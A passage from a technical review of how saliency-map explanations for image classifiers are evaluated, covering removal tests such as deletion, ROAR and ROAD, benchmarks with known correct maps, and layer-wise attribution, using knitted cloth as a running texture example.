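$$p(c \mid x_{\text{rest}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\text{rest}})}\big[p(c \mid x_{\text{rest}}, x_r)\big]$$

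They used this fill both to make maps and to test them. On 1,533 ImageNet photographs, maps made with generated fill needed fewer pixels to suppress the class than maps made with blur or noise. They concede that a map may have an advantage when the test fills the gaps with the same generator used to make the map, though maps made with simpler generators also did better than those made with blur or noise.

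When a generative model fills holes in a texture such as knitted cloth, the most plausible content is more knitting, so the class probability may hardly fall until most of the cloth is gone. This correctly answers the question Chang and colleagues ask, since no single patch is needed for the classification, but it gives every map of the cloth a poor deletion score.

Step size also affects the scores. If the four regions above are removed two at a time, the deletion score rises from 0.24 to 0.28 and the insertion score falls from 0.66 to 0.63, although neither the map nor the classifier has changed. Scores from papers that use different step sizes or fills are therefore not comparable.

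### Lost evidence or a strange image

Replacing the highlighted pixels with grey may lower the classifier's output because it removes the evidence or because the resulting image is unlike anything in the training data. A deletion curve can't distinguish between these two causes.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the images, but the first network couldn't use it.

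Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this result. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the 10% to 90% of pixels that the map ranks highest with the mean colour, train new networks from scratch on the damaged images, and measure their accuracy. If a map is good, the pixels it ranks highest should contain information that the new network can't recover from the rest of the image. For comparison, they also remove random pixels and pixels chosen by an edge detector. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over five training runs. Lower accuracy indicates a better map.

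| Pixels chosen by | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Input gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

The last two methods compute the gradient on 15 noisy copies of the image and take either the mean of the squared gradients or their variance. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the three basic methods did worse than random choice at every fraction of pixels removed, but in their results Guided Backpropagation was slightly ahead at 10%. Part of the problem was the sign of the scores. A signed map ranks pixels that count strongly against the class last, so they stay in the image and the new network can learn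 from them. Squaring the scores before ranking the pixels made the basic methods slightly better than random.

Retraining addresses the objection about strange images, but it tests a different network. If a classifier uses only the first of two pixels that are always equal, a new network trained without that pixel can use the second and be just as accurate, so a map that correctly highlights the first pixel doesn't score any better for it. ROAR measures how much information about the class remains in the images, which may not match what the original classifier used.

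Hooker and colleagues recognise the problem of redundancy and expect accuracy to drop suddenly once the last copy of the information is gone. That drop can come late. In a ROAR test on small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy didn't fall for Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were missing.

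### What the shape of the holes gives away

A retrained network can also learn from the holes left by the removed pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and the test removes it, leaving a grey hole on the same side. The retrained network can still classify the image from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

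They express this in terms of mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the damaged image after filling:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third offsets the second, but it is zero whenever the mask can be recovered from the damaged image, as it can with a fixed grey fill.

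Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), fills the holes with values interpolated from neighbouring pixels plus some noise, so that they are hard to see. With this fill, they found that skipping the retraining made no significant difference, which saves up to 99% of the computing time. The rankings also became more consistent. Under ROAR, the order of three versions of Integrated Gradients had depended on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first.

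Cloth is a hard case for both tests. A detailed map of a knitted fabric may trace the outline of each loop, and replacing those pixels with grey leaves the outlines visible. A retrained network could recognise knitting from them. ROAD's fill would hide such thin lines better, but in a larger hole it would produce a smooth area with no threads, which is easy to spot against the surrounding cloth.

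Even ROAD depends heavily on the shape of the mask. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds. Neither uses information about a classifier.

| Accuracy after retraining | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 75.6 | 71.0 | 62.0 |
| One random rectangle | 65.9 | 28.2 | 5.3 |

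The random rectangle counts as an excellent saliency map under ROAR because it can cover the whole bird, whereas scattered holes leave some of every part visible.

Song and colleagues then blurred real saliency maps before running the tests. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, even though it can't add information about the model, because the blur depends only on the map. Among unblurred maps, smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the fraction of pixels removed. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Part of these two methods' large lead may therefore come from the shape of their masks.

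On images of cloth, the test could instead favor scattered maps, because scattered holes interrupt the threads everywhere, while a removed rectangle leaves the rest of the weave intact. The bias towards smooth maps probably depends on having an object to cover, so a ranking of methods based on bird photographs may not hold for textures.

### Agreement between images and between scores

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, used methods from psychological testing to check whether removal scores are consistent. They trained one CNN on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested four saliency methods and an edge detector. They removed pixels by replacing them with either the mean colour or random colours. One score was the average drop in the class probability as they removed pixels, starting with either the most or the least important.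 Another, faithfulness, was the correlation between a pixel's saliency and the drop when they replaced only that pixel.

They examined three kinds of agreement:

- Whether a score ranks the saliency methods in the same order on every image. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings that agree no more than chance.
- Whether an image that gets a high score with one saliency method also gets a high score with the others.
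- Whether different scores agree about the maps of a single method.

In the study, the scores varied widely between images, were sensitive to details such as the fill, and could be statistically unreliable for individual maps. The method with the best average score may therefore produce a worse map than its rivals for the image someone wants to understand. The different scores also didn't seem to measure the same thing. The study covers only one small network, so it shows that these problems can occur but not how common they are.

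*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adopted the first two checks, treating consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a valid score. The bias that Song and colleagues found shows why it is not sufficient. A score that always rewarded the blurriest map could rank the methods identically on every image without measuring anything about the classifier.

### Removing cells from the cloth

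The earlier 7 by 7 grids show how texture evidence affects these tests. Both images have a logit of 9.8, which comes from four cells in the object image and from 49 nearly equal cells in the cloth image. We assume that removing a cell subtracts only that cell's contribution. The table gives the logit after removing five cells, and the area under the whole deletion curve as a fraction of the starting logit.

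| Order of removal | Object, five cells removed | Cloth, five cells removed | Object, area | Cloth, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map | 0 | 8.75 | 0.041 | 0.493 |
| Random, on average | 8.80 | 8.80 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Correct map reversed | 9.80 | 8.85 | 0.959 | 0.507 |

For the object, the correct map scores far better than a random one. For the cloth, removing any five cells lowers the logit by about a tenth, and the worst order scores almost the same as the best. This test therefore barely distinguishes a correct texture map from a random one. Artefacts from the fill or the shape of the holes could easily outweigh a difference of 0.007. Rankings of saliency methods on such images would depend mostly on these artefacts, and Krippendorff's alpha could be close to zero.

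Another problem is that deletion scores normally use the probability, which also depends on the logits of the other classes. Suppose there are only two classes, the other class has a fixed logit, and all 49 cells of the cloth contribute exactly 0.2 to the target logit. If the other logit is 2, every possible map has a deletion score of about 0.78. If it is 5, every map scores 0.49, and if it is 8, every map scores 0.20. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score cancels this effect, but the result is zero for every map.

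Retraining erases even the small differences that remain between removal orders. Covering half the cloth roughly halves the original network's logit. A new network trained on half-covered cloth can learn to give each cell twice the weight, and any half of the weave contains the same pattern. Accuracy would stay high until too little cloth was left to show a few threads, whether the cells were removed in the correct order, a random order or the reverse order.

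Removal can still help show whether the evidence for a class is spread over the image or concentrated in an object. It is probably spread out if removing random patches lowers the logit roughly in proportion to the area they cover, and removing the same area chosen by any saliency map lowers it little more. The same result could occur on an image of an object if every available map is wrong, so it helps to try removing large connected regions as well. On such an image, removing one of these regions should cause a sudden drop in the logit.

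### When the score becomes the training target

Papers in 2026 still use removal without retraining. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, propose BiCAM, a method for vision transformers that keeps negative as well as positive scores. They set the 196 patches of each image to zero one at a time, starting with either the least or the most important, and report the area under the curve for each order. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.548 with the least important patches first and 0.165 with the most important first, a difference of 0.382, compared with 0.269 for attention rollout. The comparison includes no random order, so it doesn't show how much of either curve is due to the black squares themselves.

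Su and Luo also varied a setting that controls how evenly BiCAM spreads attention over the patches. The removal score was best at a setting of 3 (0.490, against 0.463 at 2), but the overlap with the annotated objects was much better at 2 (0.370, against 0.206 at 3). They chose 2, but would have ended up with a different saliency method if they had given priority to the removal score.

AHA, the method of Schinagl and colleagues, uses deletion and insertion as its training objective. An explainer network looks at an image and a class and outputs a saliency map. Training works like this:

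1. Divide the image into a grid and average the map within each cell.
2. Sort the cells by score. Ordinary sorting has no useful gradient, so the method uses a soft version in which each cell partly occupies several ranks.
3. Use the soft ranks to blend the image with a fill, as if removing or restoring the top cells, and run the classifier on the results.
4. Adjust the explainer to lower the deletion score and raise the insertion score, with a penalty for isolated bright pixels.

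Averaged over the three fills, AHA's maps for ViT-B/16 scored 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion, a difference of 0.473. The difference was 0.212 for Grad-CAM and 0.496 for TIS, the strongest competing method. Three further training steps on each test image raised AHA's difference to 0.527.

A high score normally counts as evidence that a map reflects the classifier, but for AHA it primarily shows that the training worked. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for the quality of an explanation, and they ran other tests. Without the extra steps, AHA had the best ROAD score of four methods but came second to MDA on a score that also considers the size of the saliency values. Both tests still remove pixels, so they could share the biases of the training objective.

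Schinagl and colleagues trained an explainer for ViT-B/32, which has larger patches than ViT-B/16, and used its maps to choose which pixels to remove when testing ViT-B/16. The difference between insertion and deletion was 0.650, compared with 0.624 for MDA, which optimises each map on ViT-B/16 itself. They suggest that accurate classifiers rely on similar parts of an object, which is plausible. But it means that a map can score well by showing what classifiers usually rely on, even if it was made without using the classifier being tested.

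This matters most when a classifier does something unusual. Schinagl and colleagues retrained ViT-B/16 with a small white circle in every training photograph of sunglasses, until it classified all sunglasses with a circle correctly. The explainer for the original model highlighted the usual features but not the circle. Up to five extra training steps against the altered classifier gradually moved the map to the circle. Without those steps, making an AHA map doesn't involve running the classifier, so randomising the classifier's weights afterwards would leave the map unchanged.

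Schinagl and colleagues say that their training pushes the explainer towards compact maps aligned with objects. On the cloth, every order of removal scores almost the same, so the objective barely favours one cell over another. If the explainer still produced a neat patch, the patch would most likely come from its training on photographs of objects.

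## Tests in which the correct map is known in advance

Removal tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows which pixels the classifier used. Some researchers therefore build the images, the labels or the network themselves, so that they know which pixels can affect the output. They then check whether the saliency falls on those pixels.

In the simplest design, researchers plant a signal in the training images. If every X-ray in one class has a text tag in the corner, a network can classify them all by the tag, and a faithful map should highlight it. But the network may use something else. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on synthetic images in which both the objects in the centre and those at the edge were meant to determine the class. It reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A map that highlighted only the edge would be correct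 for this network, but it would score lower for missing the centre.

### Planted artefacts with random labels

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, deal with this problem by removing every other source of information:

1. Take photographs of two bird species that are easily confused.
2. Give each photograph a new label at random, so that the bird no longer predicts the label.
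3. Alter every photograph with a positive label and leave the others unchanged.
4. Train a ResNet-34 from scratch. Accuracy well above 50% on new images must come from the alteration.
5. Add up the absolute saliency in the region where the alteration can occur and divide by the total for the image.

The five alterations were a blur outside a central circle, a darker centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe with random pixels, and a watermark.

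The watermark region counts for both classes, because a network can recognise a negative image by its missing watermark. Earlier tests often did not account for this. The benchmark in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) required high saliency on an object that always appeared with a certain background. Zhou and colleagues also criticise this requirement, because a network trained to recognise the background could ignore the object.

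Of the 100 models trained, 70 had a test accuracy above 95%. For these models, almost all the saliency should be in the altered region. The best of five methods, a version of SHAP, put an average of 69% of the saliency in a region covering 40% of the image. A uniform map would put 40% there. Pixels inside the region therefore got about 3.3 times as much saliency, on average, as pixels outside, which is better than chance but far from correct.

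The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network predicts the negative class unless it detects the watermark. A person who checked only negative images could therefore miss the reason for the predictions.

In another experiment, they kept each original label with probability $r$ instead of choosing it at random. The bird alone then allows an accuracy $a$ of at most $r$, while the altered region allows perfect accuracy. Shapley values divide the credit for the accuracy between the two, and the region's share is

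$$\frac{\frac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-a)\big]}{\frac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-a)\big]+\frac12\big[(a-0.5)+(1-1)\big]} = 1.5-a \;\geq\; 1.5-r$$

At $r = 0.7$, for example, the region should get at least 80%. SHAP's saliency clearly followed this pattern for the watermark but not for the other alterations, even though SHAP approximates Shapley values. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than the first experiment, because SHAP divides the output for one image, whereas the formula divides the accuracy over a whole dataset.

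### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate age group from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten dog breeds. They planted a signal in the images of one class by adding a hospital tag or vertical stripes, which are easy to see, or by blurring the background, which is not easy to see.

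They then checked directly whether each network used the signal. They took images that the network had assigned to other classes, added the signal and counted how many switched to the planted class. If more than 85% switched, they considered the network dependent on the signal. If fewer than 10% switched for every class and all three signals, they called the network normal.

The table shows the structural similarity (SSIM) between each method's maps and a reference map with saliency only on the signal. The middle column is for normal networks that were given tagged images.

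| Images and method | Tag, dependent network | Tag, normal network | Blur, dependent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Hands, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Hands, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Knees, input gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Knees, Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Knees, Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
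| Dogs, input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Dogs, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Dogs, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Of the three signals, the blur is most like a global texture. It changes fine detail over a large area and has no outline of its own, though it stops at the edge of the hand, knee or dog. The networks demonstrably relied on it, but none of the maps matched the reference well. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reliably reveal such a signal, even to someone who knows to look for it.

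The conclusion may be right, but SSIM makes the blur results look worse than they are. The reference map for the tag is blank almost everywhere, so any map that is dark away from the tag matches it in most places. The reference map for the blur has a large, evenly bright background, so a speckled gradient map could have all its saliency in the background and still get a low SSIM. A network might also detect the blur from a few background edges, in which case the correct map wouldn't be evenly bright. Measuring the share of saliency in the background, as Zhou and colleagues did for their alterations, would be a fairer test.

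The paper's numbers also conflict. A second appendix table gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hands. The main text matches the low values.

The false alarms are easier to interpret. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks matched the "tag only" reference slightly better than those of networks that depended on the tag (0.76 versus 0.71). A person who saw a bright tag on such a map would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the network relied on it. One likely reason is that the tag's sharp edges can produce large gradients in any network. A normal network's logit may also respond slightly to the tag without changing the predicted class. If the map is scaled to its own maximum, this response can look as strong as real dependence.

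Adebayo and colleagues also simulated a person who doesn't know about the tag and sees only clean images. On these images, the gradient and Integrated Gradients maps from networks that depended on the tag and from normal networks had similarities of 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by the paper's scale. The maps did differ, but a person with only one network has no normal copy to compare it with, and a map of a clean image can't highlight a tag that isn't there. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is less pessimistic and argues that some kinds of explanation may still help to detect unknown signals.

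### Saliency where the network cannot look

Guaranteeing that a region doesn't matter is often easier than guaranteeing that one does. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a CNN that could not use the bottom of an image and measured how much saliency appeared there.

A feature map with two cells shows how this can happen. Suppose both cells have an activation of 1, but the rest of the network uses only the top one, so $S = A_{\text{top}}$. The gradient is (1, 0). Grad-CAM averages it to ½ and multiplies the whole feature map by that, so both cells get a score of ½. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell by its own gradient, gives the correct scores of 1 and 0.

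This error can't occur at the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, because the gradient there is the same at every position. It can occur when later layers treat positions differently, as the fully connected layers of VGG16 do.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the effect occurs in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters. In the half of the image that the network can't use, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image isn't black. This is partly because the random weights give positive and negative sums equally often, and Grad-CAM discards the negative ones. The result alone is therefore weak evidence about trained networks.

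One test used a version of VGG16 whose last feature maps were 14 by 14, with the connections from the bottom nine rows to the next layer permanently cut. Part of the image area behind those rows could still influence the top five rows, because convolutions mix neighbouring positions. The bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, had no influence. After training on ImageNet, the network had the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% without the cut.

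They then made two sets of 100 images, one by joining photographs and the other with an image generator. Each image showed two animals of the same class, one of them in the unseen area. To measure the saliency in this area, they divided the L2 norm of its scores by the L2 norm of the whole map.

Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on the joined photographs and 21.6% on the generated images. Six related methods scored between 18.5% and 55.8%, and HiResCAM scored zero. A uniform map would score 49%, so Grad-CAM put less saliency in the unseen area than elsewhere. Because the measure uses square roots, a score of 22.7% means the area contains only about 5% of the squared saliency. The correct score is still zero, and a person who saw the second animal highlighted would reasonably think the network had used it.

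HiResCAM got a perfect score, but it left the bottom 61% of the image blank, including a large area that could still influence the output through neighbouring cells.

Cloth would be a hard case for Grad-CAM. Its weave produces much the same activations on both sides of the cut, so the seen and unseen parts would get nearly equal scores, as in the two-cell example. Other researchers arrange several photographs in a grid and disconnect its cells, which allows similar tests at different layers.

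### A network that counts pixels

Zhang and colleagues went further and set all the weights by hand. Their images contain patches of several colours on a fixed background, and the task is to find the patch colour that covers the most pixels. For each colour $(R, G, B)$, the network computes

$$C(r,g,b) = \max\big(0,\; I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

at every pixel, where $I_R(r)$ is 1 if $r = R$ and 0 otherwise, and likewise for $I_G$ and $I_B$. The result is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers add up the matches, so the logit of each colour is the number of pixels that have it. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, which is within the range of ordinary small CNNs.

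Every pixel of a given colour contributes equally to that colour's logit, much as every patch of cloth contributes to the logit for "knitted". Pixels of other colours lower the target colour's probability, so the correct map also has known negative scores at those pixels.

Zhang and colleagues found that saliency methods disagreed even on these images. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP, correctly highlighted the patches but gave positive scores to some pixels and negative scores to nearby pixels of similar colour. In an image of a texture, this kind of error could look like meaningful structure in the weave.

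The researchers also added channels that respond unpredictably to colours outside the design, to imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar images. In this version, removal tests were unreliable for judging the maps. Because the researchers knew which pixels contained the evidence, this result supports the objection that deleting pixels can lower the output by making an image unfamiliar.

### Birds with removable parts

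Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They can render the same scene without the beak and record how much the logit falls. Images with missing parts are common in the training data, so a bird without a beak isn't an unusual input for the network.

For each image, they summed the saliency within each part and computed the rank correlation between these sums and the drops in the logit. They report the correlation on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table converts it back to the usual scale from -1 to 1.

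| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

The best method is different for each network. Grad-CAM ranked first on VGG16 but third on ResNet-50, where all four correlations were weak. BagNet's built-in maps had a correlation of 0.52, and BagNet had the best overall score of the 24 combinations of network and method. Hesse and colleagues suggest that BagNet did well because it processes image regions more independently, which suits a map with one score per region.

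Another test used maps for two wrong species, each of which shared two parts with the bird in the image. The map for each species should give more saliency to the parts that species shares with the bird. Grad-CAM got this right 93% of the time on VGG16 but only 48% of the time on ViT-B/16. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Removing one part at a time assumes that each part contributes separately. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, removing just one of them may hardly change the logit, so both would seem unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and point out that most saliency maps rely on it too. Some of the weak correlations may therefore be due to interactions that neither the maps nor the test can represent.

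### Logical rules

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) uses short sequences of numbers instead of images. Logical rules determine the class, and some inputs never affect it. When two inputs are joined by AND, both are needed to establish that the result is true, but one false input is enough to establish that it is false. With OR, one true input is enough to establish that the result is true, but both are needed to establish that it is false. Exclusive or, which is true if exactly one input is true, always requires both.

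They made 21 of these ANDOR datasets and trained small CNNs and transformers on them. The main results include only networks with 100% accuracy. A saliency method failed on a sequence if it scored any needed input below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. Where any of several sets of inputs was enough to determine the class, the method had to get only one set right.

| Method | Sequences with a failure |
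|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% |
| Kernel SHAP | 45% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% |
| LRP for transformers, class-token version | 53% |

These are the best, the worst and three of the other twelve methods, with both classes given equal weight. No method conveyed all the needed information consistently in any scenario. The criterion is strict, since a single irrelevant input with a high score causes a failure. With two needed and two irrelevant inputs, random scores would fail five times out of six.

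Most methods did worse when several inputs were needed together than when any one of them was enough (an OR rule). Grad-CAM and GradCAM++ tended to do worse in the OR cases, which are more like a repeated texture. But a network that sums evidence across a woven texture doesn't follow an OR rule, so this result may not apply to such a network.

Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that a network can classify every sequence correctly while its logit still responds slightly to irrelevant inputs. A map that highlighted such an input could be faithful to the network and still fail the test. Setting the weights by hand would avoid this problem.

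### Simple tasks and real ones

Tasks built from removable beaks or logical rules differ from real photographs, so a method could do badly on them but well on ordinary tasks. The usual reply is that a method that fails in a simple case can't be trusted in a hard one. Zhang and colleagues make this precise. One counterexample in a class of networks $\mathcal F$ refutes the claim that a method's faithfulness is at least $\gamma$ for every network in $\mathcal F$, though passing the test doesn't prove the claim.

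The reply is sound against general claims, but most claims could be narrower. The masked VGG16 shows that Grad-CAM isn't faithful for all CNNs, but this result doesn't extend to the last layer of networks that end in global average pooling, where the mathematics rules out this particular error. A network with hand-set colour detectors may also have much sharper responses than a trained one, and a gradient method could fail on it for that reason alone.

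Failure rates are even harder to transfer. The 26% failure rate for Integrated Gradients on ANDOR does not estimate how often it fails on photographs. Images also combine redundant and complementary evidence, as Schwenke and Atzmueller argue, but the proportions are unknown. Hesse and colleagues recommend using their benchmark alongside tests on natural images.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a saliency method before using it to analyse a real model. The developer plants a known signal in the data, trains a model that has to use it, and checks whether the method finds it. The test is much more relevant because it can use the same images, architecture and software as the real application.

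### Versions for a global texture

The table shows which of these tests would still work if the evidence filled the frame.

| Test | Spatially global version? |
|---|---|
| Random labels and a planted artefact | Not with the published score, because the region would be the whole image and every map would score 100% |
| Tag, stripe and background blur | Only in part, because the blur leaves out the subject and SSIM penalises speckle |
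| Unseen area | Nearly, because cloth can fill the whole frame while the network uses only part of it |
| Counting coloured pixels | Yes, because one colour can fill the frame and the correct map is then even |
| FunnyBirds | No, because it treats sensitivity to the whole image as a fault |
| ANDOR | No, because it has no images and needs irrelevant inputs for comparison |

Hesse and colleagues also tried adding real backgrounds and bird-part textures as distractions, but the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed.

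A test with a known answer can work for textures if the score doesn't depend on location. A developer could give photographs of cloth random labels, add faint stripes of a known width across every image in one class, and train a network to tell the classes apart. A pixel map would have no correct place to highlight, but wavelet attribution should score the scale and direction of the stripes highest. To check for false alarms, the developer could show the same striped images to a network trained on the unstriped photographs with their original labels. If that network's wavelet scores peaked at the same scale and direction, the peak wouldn't be evidence that a network relies on the stripes.

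## Comparing maps across the layers of one network

Researchers usually compute a saliency map at the pixels or at the last convolutional layer, but most methods work at any layer in between. The maps can look very different from one layer to the next. People tend to interpret the sequence as a record of how the network builds its answer, or to trust a hot spot more if it appears at several layers.

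### Splitting the network in two

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, describe a general recipe. Call the layers up to the chosen one $g$ and the remaining layers $h$, so that $S_c(x) = h(g(x))$. Then:

1. Run the image through $g$ and keep the resulting feature maps $A = g(x)$.
2. Treat $A$ as if it were the input, and apply the saliency method to $h$ alone.
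3. Add up the scores of all channels at each position.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

For gradient times input, for example, the score at position $(i,j)$ is

$$R_{ij} = \sum_k A^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Occlusion covers cells of the feature maps instead of pixels. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline for the feature maps, which could be all zeros or the feature maps of a black image. The two baselines usually differ, because a network with bias terms produces some activation even on a black image.

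The table shows what changes with depth in VGG-16. Each row describes the last layer of one of its five convolutional blocks, for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The receptive field is the area of the image that can affect one cell.

| Block | Grid | Pixels beneath one cell | Receptive field | Layers left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 × 224 | 1 × 1 | 5 × 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 112 × 112 | 2 × 2 | 14 × 14 | 12 |
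| 3 | 56 × 56 | 4 × 4 | 40 × 40 | 9 |
| 4 | 28 × 28 | 8 × 8 | 92 × 92 | 6 |
| 5 | 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 | 196 × 196 | 3 |

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layers for Grad-CAM because they expected those layers to offer the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail. In VGG-16, such a map explains only the last three layers. It shows where useful features are active, but not what in the image activated them.

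### Why a cell may not match the pixels beneath it

In the last row of the table, the enlarged map puts each cell's score on a block of 16 by 16 pixels, less than 1% of the area that can affect that cell. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls the step from the late grid to the pixels "a huge leap of trust", though it adds that CNNs preserve local information.

Training a network with global average pooling doesn't require its features to stay at the image location they came from. Suppose a filter copies the value of the cell to its right. Each layer with this filter shifts the whole pattern one cell to the left. After three such layers on a grid with 16-pixel cells, the hot spot is 48 pixels to the left of its cause, but the logit is unchanged except for effects at the border. Real CNNs don't seem to drift this much, since maps from their late layers often highlight the right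 object.

A late cell can also contain information from far beyond its own block. Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019), in *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*, set all but 2.5% of the cells in a layer of ResNet-50 to zero and then fine-tuned the later layers. In the final 7 by 7 grid, 2.5% is about one cell. Even when they kept random cells, the network correctly classified 43.0% of photographs in ImageNet and 39.5% in Places, a dataset of scenes. Large objects explain part of this, because a random cell often lands on one, but it would be surprising if a single 32-pixel block contained enough information for this accuracy.

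The link between position and content is even weaker in transformers. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) puts the patch tokens back in their grid, which assumes that each token still describes its own patch.

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, applied a model's final classifier to each patch token separately, which gives one logit per patch, and checked whether the average logit was higher on the object than on the background. They normally used the second-to-last layer, since the last layer's patch tokens usually don't affect the model's logits. The object scored higher in 98.4% of images for the standard ViT-B/16, but in only 6.4% for a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. The second model was also accurate,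 even though its maps were usually inverted, with the background scoring higher than the object.

Whether maps are normal (highlighting the object) or inverted can also vary between layers of one model. In DINOv2-L/14, a large vision transformer, maps of animals were inverted in the second-to-last layer and not clearly either in the last. Maps of other objects were not clearly either in the second-to-last layer and normal in the last. Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a toy transformer can implement the same optimal classifier in infinitely many ways, some with normal maps and some with inverted ones.

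Gradient maps might behave differently from theirs, because gradients depend on how the later layers use each token. But putting any token's score back on its patch relies on the same assumption about position.

### The grid pointing game

Rao and colleagues wanted to compare methods at the same depth. Papers often compare Grad-CAM at the last layer with Integrated Gradients at the pixels, which is unfair because Grad-CAM then explains far less of the network.

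They used the grid pointing game, an existing localisation test. It joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid, and a method makes a map for one of the four classes. The score is the share of positive saliency that falls in the correct photograph:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

Here $A^+(p)$ is the positive saliency of pixel $p$, and $x_i$ is the photograph with the target class. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The network classifies each photograph with at least 99% confidence when shown alone.

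This test works for global textures, unlike the pointing game with hand-drawn boxes. In a grid of four fabrics, the correct map for "knitted" would cover the knitted photograph evenly and score 1. But the other fabrics also contain threads, and some of these may raise the network's logit for "knitted". Rao and colleagues found the same problem in a grid with two breeds of dog, where features of one dog affected the logit for the other.

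Their remedy, DiFull, passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classifier. The other three photographs then can't affect the target logit, so any saliency on them is wrong. DiFull also puts the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight every instance of a class whether or not the classifier used it. A less strict version, DiPart, separates only the classifiers, so neighbouring photographs can still influence the logit somewhat near the borders.

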